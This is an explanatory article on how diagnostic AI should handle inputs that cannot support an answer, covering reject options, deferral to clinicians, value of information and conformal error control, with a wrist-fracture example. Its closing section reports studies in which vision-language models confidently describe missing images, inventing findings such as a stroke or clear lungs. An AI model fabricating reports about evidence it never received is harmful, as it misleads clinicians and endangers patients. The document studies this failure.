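# How a diagnostic AI should act when the input cannot support an answer

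## Unusable inputs and the possible responses

Diagnostic AI is software that takes information about a patient, usually a medical image and sometimes a written case history, and returns a finding such as a fracture, a tumour or a stage of eye disease. Developers normally judge it by how often the finding is right. But clinics also give it unsupported inputs, which lack the evidence needed to answer the question. A patient may move during an exposure, someone may attach the wrong file, or a referral may leave out half the history. Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, trace the idea of machine learning programs that can withhold an answer back to 1970. Withholding an answer is more complicated in medicine, because a patient is waiting and somebody has to decide what happens to her next.

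Suppose a woman falls on her outstretched hand and a hospital X-rays her wrist. She flinches during the X-ray, and the image is so blurred that no reader could tell whether she has broken her radius (the forearm bone on the thumb side) near the wrist. The image still goes to a fracture-detection program.

The program can answer by reporting no fracture, and it might well be right. In *Artificial intelligence-guided distal radius fracture detection on plain radiographs*, Ramadanov, John and colleagues (2025) collected a year of wrist X-rays from one German hospital, and about 60% showed no distal radius fracture. A program that always reported "no fracture" would have been right about that often without using any information from the images.

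The AI can hedge by reporting a possible fracture. This conveys some doubt, but the doubt seems to be about the bone, when the problem is the blurred image. It can request another exposure, which is the obvious choice here because a retake is easy while the patient is still next to the machine. It can also defer the decision to a clinician, who receives the same image but can examine the patient and has the authority to order a new X-ray or a CT scan, which builds cross-sectional pictures from many X-rays.

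The AI can also abstain, meaning that it gives no diagnostic answer. Requesting and deferring normally involve abstaining too, at least for the moment. If the AI only abstains, nobody has arranged the next step, so a lot depends on whether anyone notices the missing answer. Rho, a program that checks X-rays for signs of low bone density, issues a report when it finds them. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) tells doctors to follow normal screening practice whether or not a report appears, because the absence of a report does not rule out the condition. OsteoDetect, a program for adult wrist X-rays, leaves less room for confusion. According to the FDA decision summary republished by the consultancy Innolitics, it marks every image it analyses with a message confirming the analysis, whether or not it finds a fracture. Nobody should therefore mistake an unmarked image for a negative result.

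### What can be wrong with the input

Whether an input supports an answer depends on the question as much as on the image. The blurred wrist X-ray cannot show a hairline crack, but it may still show a metal plate from earlier surgery. *Unanswerable Questions about Images and Texts* (2021) sorts unanswerable questions about ordinary photographs by cause, such as detail that is too fine, a poor image, or a false premise (asking the colour of a horse when the photograph contains no horse). For medical inputs, it is most useful to ask what has gone wrong, because that determines which response could fix it.

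| Problem with the input | In the wrist case | Response that could repair it |
|---|---|---|
| Absent | The question arrives with no X-ray | Request the image |
| Wrong patient or body part | The file shows an ankle, or another woman's wrist | Request the right file |
| Degraded | Blur, poor exposure, or a frame that cuts off the joint | Request a retake if the fault lies in the image-taking; otherwise defer |
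| Incomplete | One view instead of two, or no word of an earlier fracture | Request the missing view or history |
| Outside the intended use | The patient is nine and the program is for adults | Defer |
| Usable but ambiguous | A sharp image with a faint line that could be a crack or normal bone | Hedge, defer, or request a different test such as CT |

Several of these turn up together in ordinary use. In *A Human-Algorithm Integration System for Hip Fracture Detection on Plain Radiography*, Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2020) put a hip-fracture program into the emergency departments of three Taiwanese hospitals, where doctors ran it 632 times between March and August 2019. The researchers then removed 45 images (7%) because they were of poor quality, showed the wrong thing (a chest X-ray, a CT scan) or came from children. The published accuracy covers only the remaining 587. Ramadanov and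 colleagues likewise admitted only images of adequate quality, so their figures don't measure performance on images like the blurred wrist.

A mix-up between patients is the hardest of these faults to catch. An ankle X-ray submitted in place of a wrist X-ray is easy to spot, but an X-ray of another patient's wrist can look correct, and the mistake may show only in the name on the file.

The right response to a degraded image depends on the cause. A second exposure fixes blur from movement, but not the effect of a cataract, a clouding of the eye's lens that spoils every photograph of the retina behind it. Innolitics' *IDx-DR* reproduces the FDA's 2018 decision on a device of that name, which looks for diabetic eye disease in retinal photographs. The FDA warns that if the device returns no result even after drops have widened the patient's pupils, the patient may have sight-threatening disease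 or another abnormality, such as cataract, and should see an eye specialist. In the trial behind the decision, the 73 participants without a fully analysable result differed significantly from the other 819 in the state of their lenses, but not in age, race, ethnicity or long-term blood sugar. Failure to get a usable picture can therefore be a small piece of evidence about the eye, and another retake may only waste the visit.

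It is not entirely clear when an input counts as "degraded." *Technical feasibility of automated blur detection in digital mammography* cites an experiment in which readers judged breast X-rays with simulated motion blur. Their agreement was 0.26 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

An input outside the intended use is different because it may contain all the evidence needed for an answer. A sharp X-ray of a nine-year-old's wrist can show a fracture clearly, but nobody has shown that this particular program reads children's bones correctly. The limits can vary by both age and body part. *Commercially available artificial intelligence tools for fracture detection* lists the US version of BoneView, a fracture detector from the French company Gleamer, as covering wrists from the age of two but hips only in patients over 21.

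The remaining case is a sharp image with a faint line, where the input is fine but the model (or the radiologist) is unsure. Hendrickx and colleagues distinguish ambiguity rejection, which means declining a case where the model cannot recover the relation between the features and the answer, from novelty rejection, which means declining a case too unlike the training examples. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) keeps the same distinction. These terms correspond poorly to ambiguous and unsupported inputs, because both describe how a case relates to the model and its training data. If the training set was full of blurred wrist images, another one is not novel, but it still cannot show the crack. A sharp image from a new brand of scanner is novel and may fully support the answer. The scheme classes missing features, and therefore incomplete cases, under ambiguity.

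### How different systems decline

An image classifier outputs a confidence score, a number that should indicate how likely a finding is to be right. Developers divide this scale into bands. BoneView, in the version that Ramadanov and colleagues used, reports a fracture as "positive" above 90%, "doubtful" between 50% and 90%, and negative below that. The scale has a band for uncertain positives but none for uncertain negatives, so a blurred image that happened to score 30% would be reported as negative unless a separate check stopped it first.

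Hendrickx and colleagues call such a check a separated rejector, meaning a filter that runs before the classifier and does not use its output. Anyone can see why the filter rejected an input, but it cannot learn from the classifier's mistakes. OsteoDetect has a filter of this kind, which admits images by properties such as the patient's age, the type of scan and the body part. The FDA summary does not list blur among these properties. The filter relies partly on labels in the image file, and according to the summary, performance may drop when those labels are wrong.

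Filters can also reject usable inputs. Oppenheimer, Lüken and colleagues (2023), in *A Prospective Approach to Integration of AI Fracture Detection Software in Radiographs*, ran BoneView on 1,163 examinations in a Berlin hospital. The software rejected 11 of them, ten of the spine and one of the ribs, after misclassifying them as chest or abdominal X-rays, which it does not support. One of the 11 showed a fracture. All 11 were false abstentions, meaning that the system declined to answer although the input supported an answer.

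A vision-language model takes images and text and answers in text, so it can give any of the five responses. It can also write a fluent report on an image that nobody supplied, an error known as a mirage. Whether it declines depends heavily on the prompt. *How Medical VLMs Underutilize Their Vision Encoders* (2026) tested a medical model, MedGemma-4B, by asking it to diagnose 200 photographs in which the main skin lesion was covered. The model abstained on 12% of the images when the prompt called for a direct answer and on 72% when it called for a description first. Under the direct prompt, its default diagnosis was basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer.

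With free-text answers, the tester must also decide what counts as declining. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026) searches the answers for phrases such as "cannot assess" and "please provide", which counts abstentions and requests for input together. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) accepts any open-ended reply that acknowledges the gap, expresses appropriate uncertainty or asks a clarifying question, so hedged answers also count. Rates from two such studies cannot be compared without first checking how each defines declining.

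A vision-language model can state a confidence in its text, but the number may be little guide to whether the answer is correct. In *Answer or Defer?*, Sabbaghziarani, Ghazvinian and colleagues (2026) had eight models look for tumours in single images from brain MRI scans. One of them, Gemma-4-12B, gave an average confidence of 97% both when it correctly reported a tumour and when it reported one that was not there.

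Devices that control image capture have an advantage over both because they run while the patient is still in front of the camera. When an examination fails on image quality or procedure, IDx-DR returns feedback that helps the operator take and submit better photographs. If there is still no result, the FDA calls for retesting at once or referring the patient to an eye specialist. A program that receives the wrist X-ray after the woman has gone home can also request a retake, but that requires a second visit.

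### Counting what a system declines

Kompa, Snoek and Beam (2021), in *Second opinion needed*, made an early case for letting medical software say "I don't know". They noted that four of the most widely cited medical models since 2016 had no mechanism for abstaining, whereas doctors routinely consult colleagues about unusual cases. To show what such a mechanism could use, they trained a heart-disease model on 1,000 resampled versions of the same data and compared its predictions for two patients. The average predicted risks were fairly close, at 55% and 65%, but the predictions varied about twice as much for one patient as for the other (standard deviations of 15.3 and 7.6 percentage points). More information is needed about the patient with the wider spread before anybody acts.

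Kompa and colleagues also hoped that uncertainty would expose unfamiliar inputs. For example, a program that locates organs in scans should be highly uncertain about a patient whose organs are mirrored. They wrote that a "properly calibrated" model should report high uncertainty for values outside the typical range of its training data. Calibration may not be enough for this. A model is calibrated when its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. That match is an average over a set of cases. A model that is calibrated at one hospital can be miscalibrated at the next because of distribution shift, a difference between the cases a model is used on and those in its training data. Hendrickx and colleagues add that discriminative classifiers, which learn only how to separate one diagnosis from another, cannot in general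 determine whether a case departs from the training set.

Calibration is also not enough to identify which cases a system should decline. A model that assigns 90% confidence to its answer on every image and is right on 90% of them is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence can't be used to separate the wrong answers from the right ones.

Selective prediction means answering only the cases that pass a reliability threshold. Coverage is the share of all cases that the system answers, and selective risk is the error rate among those answers. Suppose a model would get 100 of 1,000 images wrong, and it declines 200 images that include 60 of those errors. Coverage is then 800/1,000, or 80%, and selective risk is 40/800, or 5%, down from 10% without declining. Declining 200 images at random would catch about 20 errors and leave selective risk at about 80/800, or 10%, so the whole gain comes from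 how well the reliability score ranks the cases.

The model would have been right on the other 140 declined images. Some of these may not be false abstentions, because the model could have guessed correctly on an unusable image. Some of the 60 errors could also have been misreadings of usable images. Counting false abstentions therefore requires someone to judge whether each declined image was usable.

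Real scores can rank answers much less accurately than the one in this example. On images from brain-tumour patients, Sabbaghziarani and colleagues found no threshold for any of their eight models that kept errors to at most 5% of the remaining answers, even when they chose the threshold after seeing the results. Rescaling the scores to improve calibration would not have helped, because it does not change their order.

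With a good ranking, a higher threshold lowers the selective risk. A system that declines everything makes no errors, but its patients still need a diagnosis. The woman with the sore wrist waits for a radiologist, whose queue is now longer, or travels back for another X-ray. Hedging can also lead to more tests. In *Artificial intelligence‐based diagnosis of non‐displaced femoral neck fractures*, a program labelled five of 62 patients without a hip fracture "doubtful", and on the program's result alone those five would probably have needed a CT scan. How often a system should decline depends on how much harm or expense an error, a delay and a referral each cause.

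The usual plot of selective risk against coverage shows none of this. Konuk, Welch and colleagues point out in *A framework for assessing joint human-AI systems based on uncertainty estimation* that it makes permanent abstention look like the best policy, because declined cases drop out of the count. They included those cases by scoring every diagnosis, whether a doctor or the program had made it, on ultrasound images of ovarian tumours that 66 doctors had also assessed. Referring some cases to doctors gave better results than either the doctors or the program alone, but beyond a certain number of referrals the combined results got worse again.

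## The theory of answering, asking, deferring and abstaining

Once someone has rated how bad errors, delays and referrals are on a common scale, choosing between answering and declining is mostly arithmetic. *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) gave the optimal rule for pattern recognition systems that may reject a case. Much of the later theory extends this rule or drops one of its assumptions.

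### Chow's rule

If a program has a correct probability for every possible diagnosis of a case, it can calculate the expected loss of each answer by multiplying the loss from each possible mistake (a number for how bad it is) by its probability and adding the results. The best answer is the one with the lowest expected loss. Declining has a fixed loss. The program should answer if the best answer's expected loss is lower than the loss from declining, and decline if it is higher. No other policy does better on average, because the total loss is a sum over cases and this rule minimizes the expected loss in each case.

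Chow gave all errors the same penalty. If the penalty is 1 for an error and 0.1 for declining to answer, the program should answer only when it is at least 90% sure. *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2023) credits later writers with the version of Chow's rule for unequal penalties. Medical diagnosis requires that version because missing a broken wrist is usually worse than splinting a sound one.

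Let p be the probability that the woman who fell on her hand has a fracture. For illustration, suppose a missed fracture has a loss of 10, a false alarm a loss of 1 and a clinician's review a loss of 0.5. Reporting "no fracture" then has an expected loss of 10p, because the report is wrong with probability p. Reporting "fracture" has an expected loss of 1 − p, and review has a loss of 0.5 whatever p is.

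| Probability of fracture | Report "no fracture" | Report "fracture" | Clinician review | Cheapest option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.20 | 0.98 | 0.50 | Report "no fracture" |
| 10% | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.50 | Review |
| 20% | 2.00 | 0.80 | 0.50 | Review |
| 70% | 7.00 | 0.30 | 0.50 | Report "fracture" |

Reporting "no fracture" has a lower expected loss than review when 10p is less than 0.5, so when p is below 0.05. Reporting "fracture" does when 1 − p is less than 0.5, so when p is above 0.5. Between these values, review has the lowest expected loss. The program therefore needs 95% confidence to clear a wrist but only 50% to report a fracture, so a single confidence threshold can't work for both decisions. For example, it should defer at p = 0.1, when it is 90% confident that the wrist is sound, but report a fracture at p = 0.6, when it is only 60% confident that the wrist is broken.

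BoneView's bands would fit these costs badly. If its scores were true probabilities of fracture (they may not be), every case worth reviewing would score below 50%, where the "doubtful" band starts, and get a negative result.

The expected loss of the better answer is highest when p is 1/11, where both answers have an expected loss of about 0.91. If the loss from review is greater than that, the program should never defer.

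A missed fracture and ten minutes of a radiologist's time are hard to measure in the same units. Franc and colleagues analyse two ways around this. A hospital can set the highest error rate it will accept among the answered cases and then answer as many as possible, or it can fix the share of cases that the program must answer and then minimise the errors. They prove that both approaches lead to the same kind of strategy as Chow's, which ranks cases by the expected loss of the best answer and answers those below a threshold. Cases exactly on the threshold may need to be decided at random. A hospital that sets a 5% error target has therefore also implicitly decided how to weigh a review against an error, even if nobody has calculated it.

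All of this assumes that the probabilities are right. According to *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000), Chow's rule stops being optimal when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and a separate threshold for each class gives a better trade-off. For example, if the program assigns a 4% probability of fracture to patients of whom 8% have one, it would clear them all, and the true expected loss would be 0.8 per patient instead of the 0.5 for review.

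### Paying for another view

Chow's rule does not include the option of requesting more input. Suppose that p is 0.2 after the first X-ray, so the best answer has an expected loss of 0.8 and review has a loss of 0.5. The program could instead request a second view of the wrist from another angle, which adds a loss of 0.1. On the second view, the program detects 90% of fractures and clears 90% of unbroken wrists, and its errors are independent of those on the first view.

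Of 1,000 women in this position, 200 would have a fracture, and the second view would be positive for 180 of them and negative for 20. Of the 800 without a fracture, 80 would have a positive view and 720 a negative one. Of the 260 women with a positive view, 69% have a fracture, so the program should report one. Of the 740 with a negative view, only 2.7% have a fracture, so the program should clear them. With a loss of 1 for each false alarm and 10 for each missed fracture, the 80 false alarms and 20 missed fractures give a total loss of 280, or 0.28 per woman. Adding 0.1 for the second view brings this to 0.38, which is lower than the loss from deferring.

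A retake only helps if the second view adds information. If the woman can't hold her hand still and the retake is as blurred as the original, p stays at 0.2 and the case goes to a clinician anyway. The total is then 0.6, and deferring straight away would have saved 0.1. If the retake will either come out well or add nothing, the expected total is 0.6 minus 0.22 times the chance that it comes out well, so it is worth requesting when that chance is above about 45%. The chance is probably higher than that for a retake after a flinch, and probably lower for a retinal photograph of an eye with a dense cataract.

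These figures also depend heavily on the independence assumption. If the program tends to misread the same hairline cracks from every angle, a negative second view is much less reassuring.

The value of information is the expected loss from acting now minus the expected loss from acting after seeing the new evidence, leaving out any loss from obtaining that evidence. Here it is 0.5 − 0.28 = 0.22, so the second view would be worth requesting if obtaining it added a loss of less than 0.22. Evidence has no value in this sense unless it could change the decision. If p were 0.005, even a positive second view would raise it only to 0.043. The program should still report "no fracture", so the view would have no value.

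Doctors face the same problem when they decide whether to order a test. Pauker and Kassirer (1980), in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, considered a doctor who can withhold treatment, order a test or treat immediately. They derived two probabilities of disease that separate these choices. The doctor should withhold treatment below the lower one, the "testing" threshold, treat immediately above the higher one, the "test-treatment" threshold, and test only between them. Both thresholds depend on the test's reliability and risks and on the treatment's benefits and risks.

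The wrist example has the same structure once a second view is available. Repeating the calculation for every value of p shows that the program should report "no fracture" below about 1.7%, report "fracture" above about 70%, and request the view in between. A clinician gets the case only if p is between 5% and 50% after the second view. Deferring immediately never has the lowest expected loss, but when p is about 32%, requesting the view is better by only 0.01. If the view added a loss of 0.12 instead of 0.1, some patients should again go straight to a clinician.

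### Inputs with no evidence

Now suppose that the program receives no X-ray, and that 3% of the patients sent for this examination have a fracture. The program's best estimate is then p = 0.03. Reporting "no fracture" has an expected loss of 0.3 and review has a loss of 0.5, so under Chow's rule the program should report "no fracture", even though it has no image to examine.

The probability here is correct, so better calibration would not help. The fracture rate determines the response. In Ramadanov and colleagues' German hospital, where the rate is 40%, a missing image would give p = 0.4, and the same rule would send the case to a clinician, even though the evidence is equally absent in both places.

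Adding the option to request the X-ray only partly fixes this. Suppose a request adds a loss of 0.1 and the program reads the new image as accurately as it read the second view above. At a base rate of 3%, the expected loss is about 0.19 for requesting the X-ray and 0.3 for answering without it, so the program should request it. At a base rate of 1%, the expected losses are 0.16 and 0.1, so the program should again answer without the X-ray.

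Someone who receives a report of "no fracture" from the program will treat it as new evidence, even if the program had no image and "no fracture" was just a good bet given the costs. Doctors often make the same bet when they send patients home without an X-ray because a fracture is unlikely, but they know that there was no X-ray. Suppose a doctor has examined the woman's wrist and puts the chance of a fracture at 20%. A negative reading with the accuracy assumed above would lower it to 2.7%, and sending her home would have an expected cost of 0.27. If the program had no image, the chance is still 20% and the expected cost is 2.

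The calculation left this harm out because it priced only whether the answer was true. We could add a charge for reports that claim evidence they don't have, but the program can apply that charge only if something has first established whether the evidence is there. So the validity of the input needs its own check. (Training that rewards correct answers and gives no credit for declining also favours the blind guess.)

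*Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection* (2023) formalizes part of this argument. It adds a penalty for accepting inputs from outside the distribution the classifier was built for. When the penalty is zero, the best rule reduces to Chow's.

Franc, Paplham and Prusa (2024), in *SCOD*, showed that the best selector needs two numbers for each input. The first is the expected loss from the classifier's answer, assuming the input is ordinary. The second is a likelihood ratio, which is the input's likelihood under the foreign distribution divided by its likelihood under the ordinary one. The selector adds a multiple of the ratio to the expected loss and declines the case if the sum is too high. An empty frame can have a low expected loss, as in the 3% example, but its likelihood ratio will be huge if the ordinary data contained no empty frames. A sharp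 X-ray with a faint line has a high expected loss and a low likelihood ratio.

They also proved that, without assumptions about the data, no algorithm can reliably learn a near-optimal selector from ordinary cases alone. A collection of good wrist X-rays, for example, gives no information about what else people will upload. Their method also uses unlabelled inputs from a mixture of ordinary and foreign cases, which a developer could record while the program is in use.

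However, a familiar input, such as a blurred wrist image, can contain no evidence. Hendrickx and colleagues note that filters which run before the classifier typically detect only novelty, because they compare each case with the training set. An input check for medical images also has to establish that the file contains an image, that the image shows the right body part of the right patient, and that it is sharp and complete enough for the question. Developers could train a filter for sharpness and completeness on images that radiologists have marked as ungradable. The cost calculation then applies to the inputs that pass.

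The filter will also make mistakes, and the same arithmetic applies to them. Rejecting a usable X-ray leads to a needless retake or review, a loss of about 0.1 or 0.5 on the scale used here. Accepting an unusable one can lead to a loss of 10 if the program clears a patient who has a fracture. A filter for this program should therefore lean towards rejection, though how far depends on how often unusable images arrive.

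### Risk-coverage curves

When an input does contain evidence, the main question is how many cases a program can answer at a given error rate. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, define a selective classifier as a pair of functions. The first, f, gives the answer, and the second, g, gives the probability of releasing it. In most practical systems, that probability is either 0 or 1. Coverage is the average of g over all cases.

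Each threshold gives one value of coverage and one of selective risk. Plotting these pairs gives the risk-coverage curve. At full coverage, the curve shows the error rate of a program that never declines. Its other end is the greatest coverage at which the program makes no errors.

El-Yaniv and Wiener asked how much coverage a program could keep if it were never allowed to be wrong. If one rule in a finite list of candidates is exactly right, the program can avoid errors by answering only when all the candidates that fit its training data agree. The right rule is always among them, so a unanimous answer must be correct. The guaranteed upper limit on the share of cases the program declines shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of training examples.

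This guarantee can fail when there are infinitely many candidates. Even with linear classifiers, which separate two classes with a straight line or its equivalent in more dimensions, a program that must never err has to decline every case for some distributions of cases. El-Yaniv and Wiener also found more favourable distributions, where it can keep substantial coverage.

These results assume noise-free data, meaning that the input determines the diagnosis. A blurred X-ray violates this assumption because the same grey smear can come from a broken or an intact wrist, so no rule that uses only the smear can always be right.

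*What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) measures how far real programs fall short of a perfect ranking, which places every correct answer above every wrong one. With such a ranking, a program that is right on 90% of cases makes no errors until coverage passes 90%. At 95% coverage, it has to include some wrong answers, and its accuracy falls to 0.90/0.95, or about 94.7%. In the earlier example, where declining 200 of 1,000 images left a selective risk of 5%, a perfect ranking would have left no errors.

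They trace the gap to five sources:

- The inputs are ambiguous, so even the best possible classifier would make errors.
- The model is too limited to learn the right relation.
- The confidence score ranks the cases badly.
- The test set is small, which makes the measured curve noisy.
- Practical faults remain, including imperfect training and distribution shift.

Their experiments confirm that rescaling the scores alone does little to close the gap. Calibrators that also use features of the input can reorder the cases, and these gave meaningful improvements.

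Rabanser and Papernot call the first source irreducible, which is true for a given input, but a clinic can sometimes change the input. If blur has erased a crack from an X-ray, better training cannot recover it, but another X-ray can show it. Selective prediction treats each input as fixed, so its theory cannot distinguish errors that a better model could fix from errors that a retake could fix.

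### Learning to defer

Unlike the risk-coverage curve, Chow's rule assigns a penalty to each declined case. The penalty is fixed, at 0.5 in the wrist example, as though the clinician did equally well with every patient. In *Predict Responsibly*, Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) replaced the fixed penalty with the decision-maker's own loss on each case, an approach they called learning to defer. They proved that rejection with a fixed penalty is the special case in which the decision-maker's loss is constant.

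The expected loss from deferring has two parts, the reviewer's time and the reviewer's mistakes. Suppose the clinician's time counts as a loss of 0.3, and that after examining the wrist the clinician misses 5% of fractures and raises a false alarm on 5% of sound wrists. At p = 0.2, those mistakes add an expected loss of 0.14, so the total for deferring is 0.44. If the case instead goes to an inexperienced doctor who sees only the blurred image, misses 30% of fractures and raises a false alarm on 10% of sound wrists, the mistakes add 0.68 and the total is 0.98. That is more than the expected loss of 0.8 from reporting "fracture" straight away.

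Madras and colleagues give the example of a model that performs poorly on melanomas without pigment. If it defers based only on its own uncertainty, it will pass these cases to a doctor. But if the doctor is even worse at recognising them, it may be better for the model to answer. The model can also defer cases it is fairly sure of because the doctor is more accurate on them. They add that if a doctor's decisions are biased against a group of patients, a less biased model should probably defer less often on that group. They tested the method on partly synthetic data with simulated decision-makers, because real decisions were hard to obtain and evaluate.

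*Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) derives the best rule for the case where all errors are equally bad. The program should defer when the expert is at least as likely to be right as the program's best guess. If that guess has an 80% chance of being right, the program should defer to a doctor who would be right in 90% of such cases, but not to one who would be right in 70%. The doctor may have information that the program lacks, such as where the wrist hurts. The program therefore has to predict from the image alone how likely the doctor is to be right with that extra information.

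Mozannar and Sontag train such a program by adding "defer" as a class alongside the diagnoses. Every training case pushes the network towards the correct diagnosis, and cases that the expert got right also push it towards deferring. They prove that minimising this training loss over all possible functions leads to the best rule. Developers need the expert's decisions on cases where the true diagnosis is known.

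Training the classifier and the deferral rule together can also help, because a simple classifier trained alone is fitted to all patients and may fit none of them well. Mozannar and Sontag describe two groups of patients, one of which the expert classifies perfectly, so the classifier should be fitted only to the other. Adding a confidence score afterwards cannot achieve this, because training has already used the classifier's limited capacity on both groups.

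Learning to defer does not solve the missing-image problem. If missed fractures and false alarms count equally, and 3% of patients have a fracture, answering "no fracture" without an image is right 97% of the time. The system would therefore never defer to a clinician who examines the patient and is right 95% of the time. And if the training records contain only good X-rays, they include no examples of how doctors perform when the X-ray is bad.

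*Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) adds requests for information to the same calculation. Its system chooses both who should decide and what extra information that person or program should get. For each expert, the system finds the source of information with the lowest expected total of loss and fees, with "none" as one of the options, and then picks the combination of expert and source with the lowest total. For a given expert, a source is better than none exactly when it is expected to reduce the loss by more than its fee, which is the value-of-information rule again.

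The value of a source depends on who uses it. A second view might prevent many of the fracture program's errors but add little for a surgeon who has already felt the bone move. Montreuil and colleagues also show that an obvious way of training such a system can fail. If developers multiply a loss for choosing the expert by a loss for choosing the information, an expensive source that nobody would use can count against the expert who has access to it.

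In one example, the first expert has a cost of 0.10 without extra information and 0.90 with it, while the second has a cost of 0.20 either way. The best choice is the first expert without the extra information, but the multiplied loss favours the second. The proposed method avoids this error. It was tested on FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, and on a dataset about acquiring sensitive features, but has not been tested on retakes and second views.

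### Conformal error control

In practice, somebody has to choose a threshold from a limited number of cases, and the error rate in those cases may be lower than in later ones. Conformal methods choose the threshold in a way that comes with a mathematical guarantee. Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, describes the standard version, conformal risk control. For a diagnostic program it could work like this:

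1. Collect a calibration set of n cases with known diagnoses, separate from the training data.
2. Give each case a loss of 1 if the program answers it wrongly, and 0 if the program answers correctly or declines. Raising the confidence threshold can only reduce this loss.
3. Choose the highest acceptable average loss, α.
4. Use the lowest threshold at which the total loss on the calibration set is no more than α(n + 1) − 1.

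With 199 X-rays and a limit of 5%, the total in step 4 is 0.05 × 200 − 1 = 9. The hospital uses the lowest threshold at which the program wrongly answers no more than nine of the 199. This guarantees that the next patient has at most a 5% chance of getting a wrong answer. Subtracting 1 allows for the worst case, in which the next patient's answer is also wrong, making ten errors in 200 cases, or exactly 5%.

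This limits wrong answers as a share of all patients, including those whom the program declines. If the program answers only half of them, a 5% rate overall means 10% of its answers are wrong. Doctors would probably care more about that second number, the selective risk, but the standard method can't guarantee a limit on it, because selective risk does not always fall as the threshold rises. If ten of 100 answers are wrong and a higher threshold removes one correct answer, the error rate rises from 10/100 to 10/99.

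Angelopoulos proves a somewhat weaker guarantee for selective risk, which may exceed the target α by up to 2 × max(α, 1 − α) × E[K]/(n + 1). K is the largest number of places that removing a single case moves the threshold in the ranked list, and E[K] is its average. With 999 calibration cases, a 5% target and an average K of five, the risk may exceed the target by just under one percentage point. Programs that rank their cases well should have a small K, so this guarantee also depends on the ranking.

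An older method, conformal prediction, returns a set of possible diagnoses that contains the true one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. (Researchers call this probability coverage too, but here the word means how often the set contains the right diagnosis.) *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker, 2025) argues that it is a misuse of the method to treat a set with only one diagnosis as a confident answer and defer the rest, because the guarantee does not apply to single-diagnosis sets on their own.

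In their example with two diagnoses, a program could return both diagnoses for 90% of patients and a single, wrong diagnosis for the other 10%. It would meet the 90% target even though every definite answer it gave was wrong. Real classifiers tend to do better because their most confident answers are usually more accurate, but that comes from the classifier, not the conformal method.

Newer methods deal with the selection step explicitly. *Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2025) uses one threshold to decide which cases to accept and another to decide how many diagnoses to include for each. StratCP, the method in Zitnik Lab's *Act or Defer*, controls the error rate among the patients it selects for immediate action.

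#### What the guarantee assumes

All of these guarantees require the calibration cases and the new cases to be exchangeable. Roughly, this means that the new patient could just as well have been one of the calibration patients. If a hospital calibrates the program only on X-rays of adequate quality, the guarantees do not cover the blurred wrist X-ray.

The guarantee is also an average over both the calibration data and the new case, as *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) specifies. A hospital that happens to draw an unusually easy calibration set may therefore have an error rate above 5% for as long as it keeps the threshold.

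Conformal prediction also gives no guarantee for a particular patient or type of patient. Mehrtens and colleagues applied it to classifiers trained to distinguish seven skin conditions. The prediction sets met their overall target, but they contained the right diagnosis more often than the target for ordinary moles and less often for all the other conditions, including melanoma. In a hypothetical case they describe, where 95% of patients are white and 5% are black, the sets could contain the right diagnosis for 92% of white patients and only 62% of black patients and still average over 90%. *Scaling Full Conformal Image Classifiers* (2026), which proposes a more stable way of building such sets, repeats the warning about subgroups.

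An average error rate can also hide failures on unsupported inputs. If 1% of requests arrive without an image and the program gets all of them wrong, along with 4% of the other cases, its overall error rate is still just under 5%. Calibrating separately for each group would help, but requires enough labelled cases in every group, which is difficult for rare diseases or rare combinations of patient characteristics. For missing images, checking the input is much simpler.

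The guarantee no longer holds when the cases change. Mehrtens and colleagues trained a tumour classifier on tissue images from three medical centres, and its prediction sets fell short of their target on images from two others. Recalibrating with 1,000 images from the new centres restored the guarantee. The sets also fell short on images from the original centres when the researchers changed only the mix of diagnoses. A hospital where fractures are more common could therefore lose the guarantee even if its X-ray machines are identical. Konuk and colleagues caution that a threshold for deferring to doctors may also not carry over to unfamiliar hospitals or scanners.

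The shortfall can be large. *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026) examined models for chronic kidney disease whose prediction sets were meant to contain the right answer 90% of the time. On patient records from a different source, they contained it only 22% to 25% of the time. One model gave a single answer for every patient, which looks decisive, but about three quarters of those answers were wrong.

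Good results before deployment may give little warning of this. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026), a case study using COVID-19 data, also had a 90% target. Coverage was mostly close to that target on the validation data, ranging from 83.6% to 99.9%, but ranged from 12% to 100% on the later test data.

The kidney study suggests using such a collapse in coverage as an alarm, since it indicates that the model is working outside its valid domain. But a hospital needs the true diagnoses to calculate coverage, and by the time it has them, the model may already have given many patients the wrong answer.

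## Tests with missing or wrong images

A missing image is the simplest unsupported input to test, because nobody has to judge image quality. An upload may fail or a user may forget the attachment, and the model should then ask for the image. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) measured how often leading vision-language models describe the missing image instead. Their test, Phantom-0, has 200 questions about images, ten in each of 20 categories, from chest X-rays and skin lesions to birds and licence plates. They sent the questions without the images and, in the first experiment, without further instructions.

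The models were versions of OpenAI's GPT-5, Google's Gemini-2.5-Pro and Gemini-3-Pro, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. On average, they confidently described the absent image more than 60% of the time. GPT-5 also classified the answers, counting as a mirage any that neither mentioned the missing image nor expressed doubt. A hedged answer about a nonexistent X-ray, such as "possible pneumonia", was therefore not counted, although it is just as baseless.

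Many of the answers read like real reports. When asked to interpret a chest X-ray, GPT-5 described clear lungs and a normal heart outline and found no acute abnormality. When asked to check an MRI scan for signs of a stroke, Gemini-3-Pro reported a large one in the left half of the brain. GPT-5 identified the tissue on a missing microscope slide as kidney, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 identified it as heart muscle, each with plausible anatomical detail.

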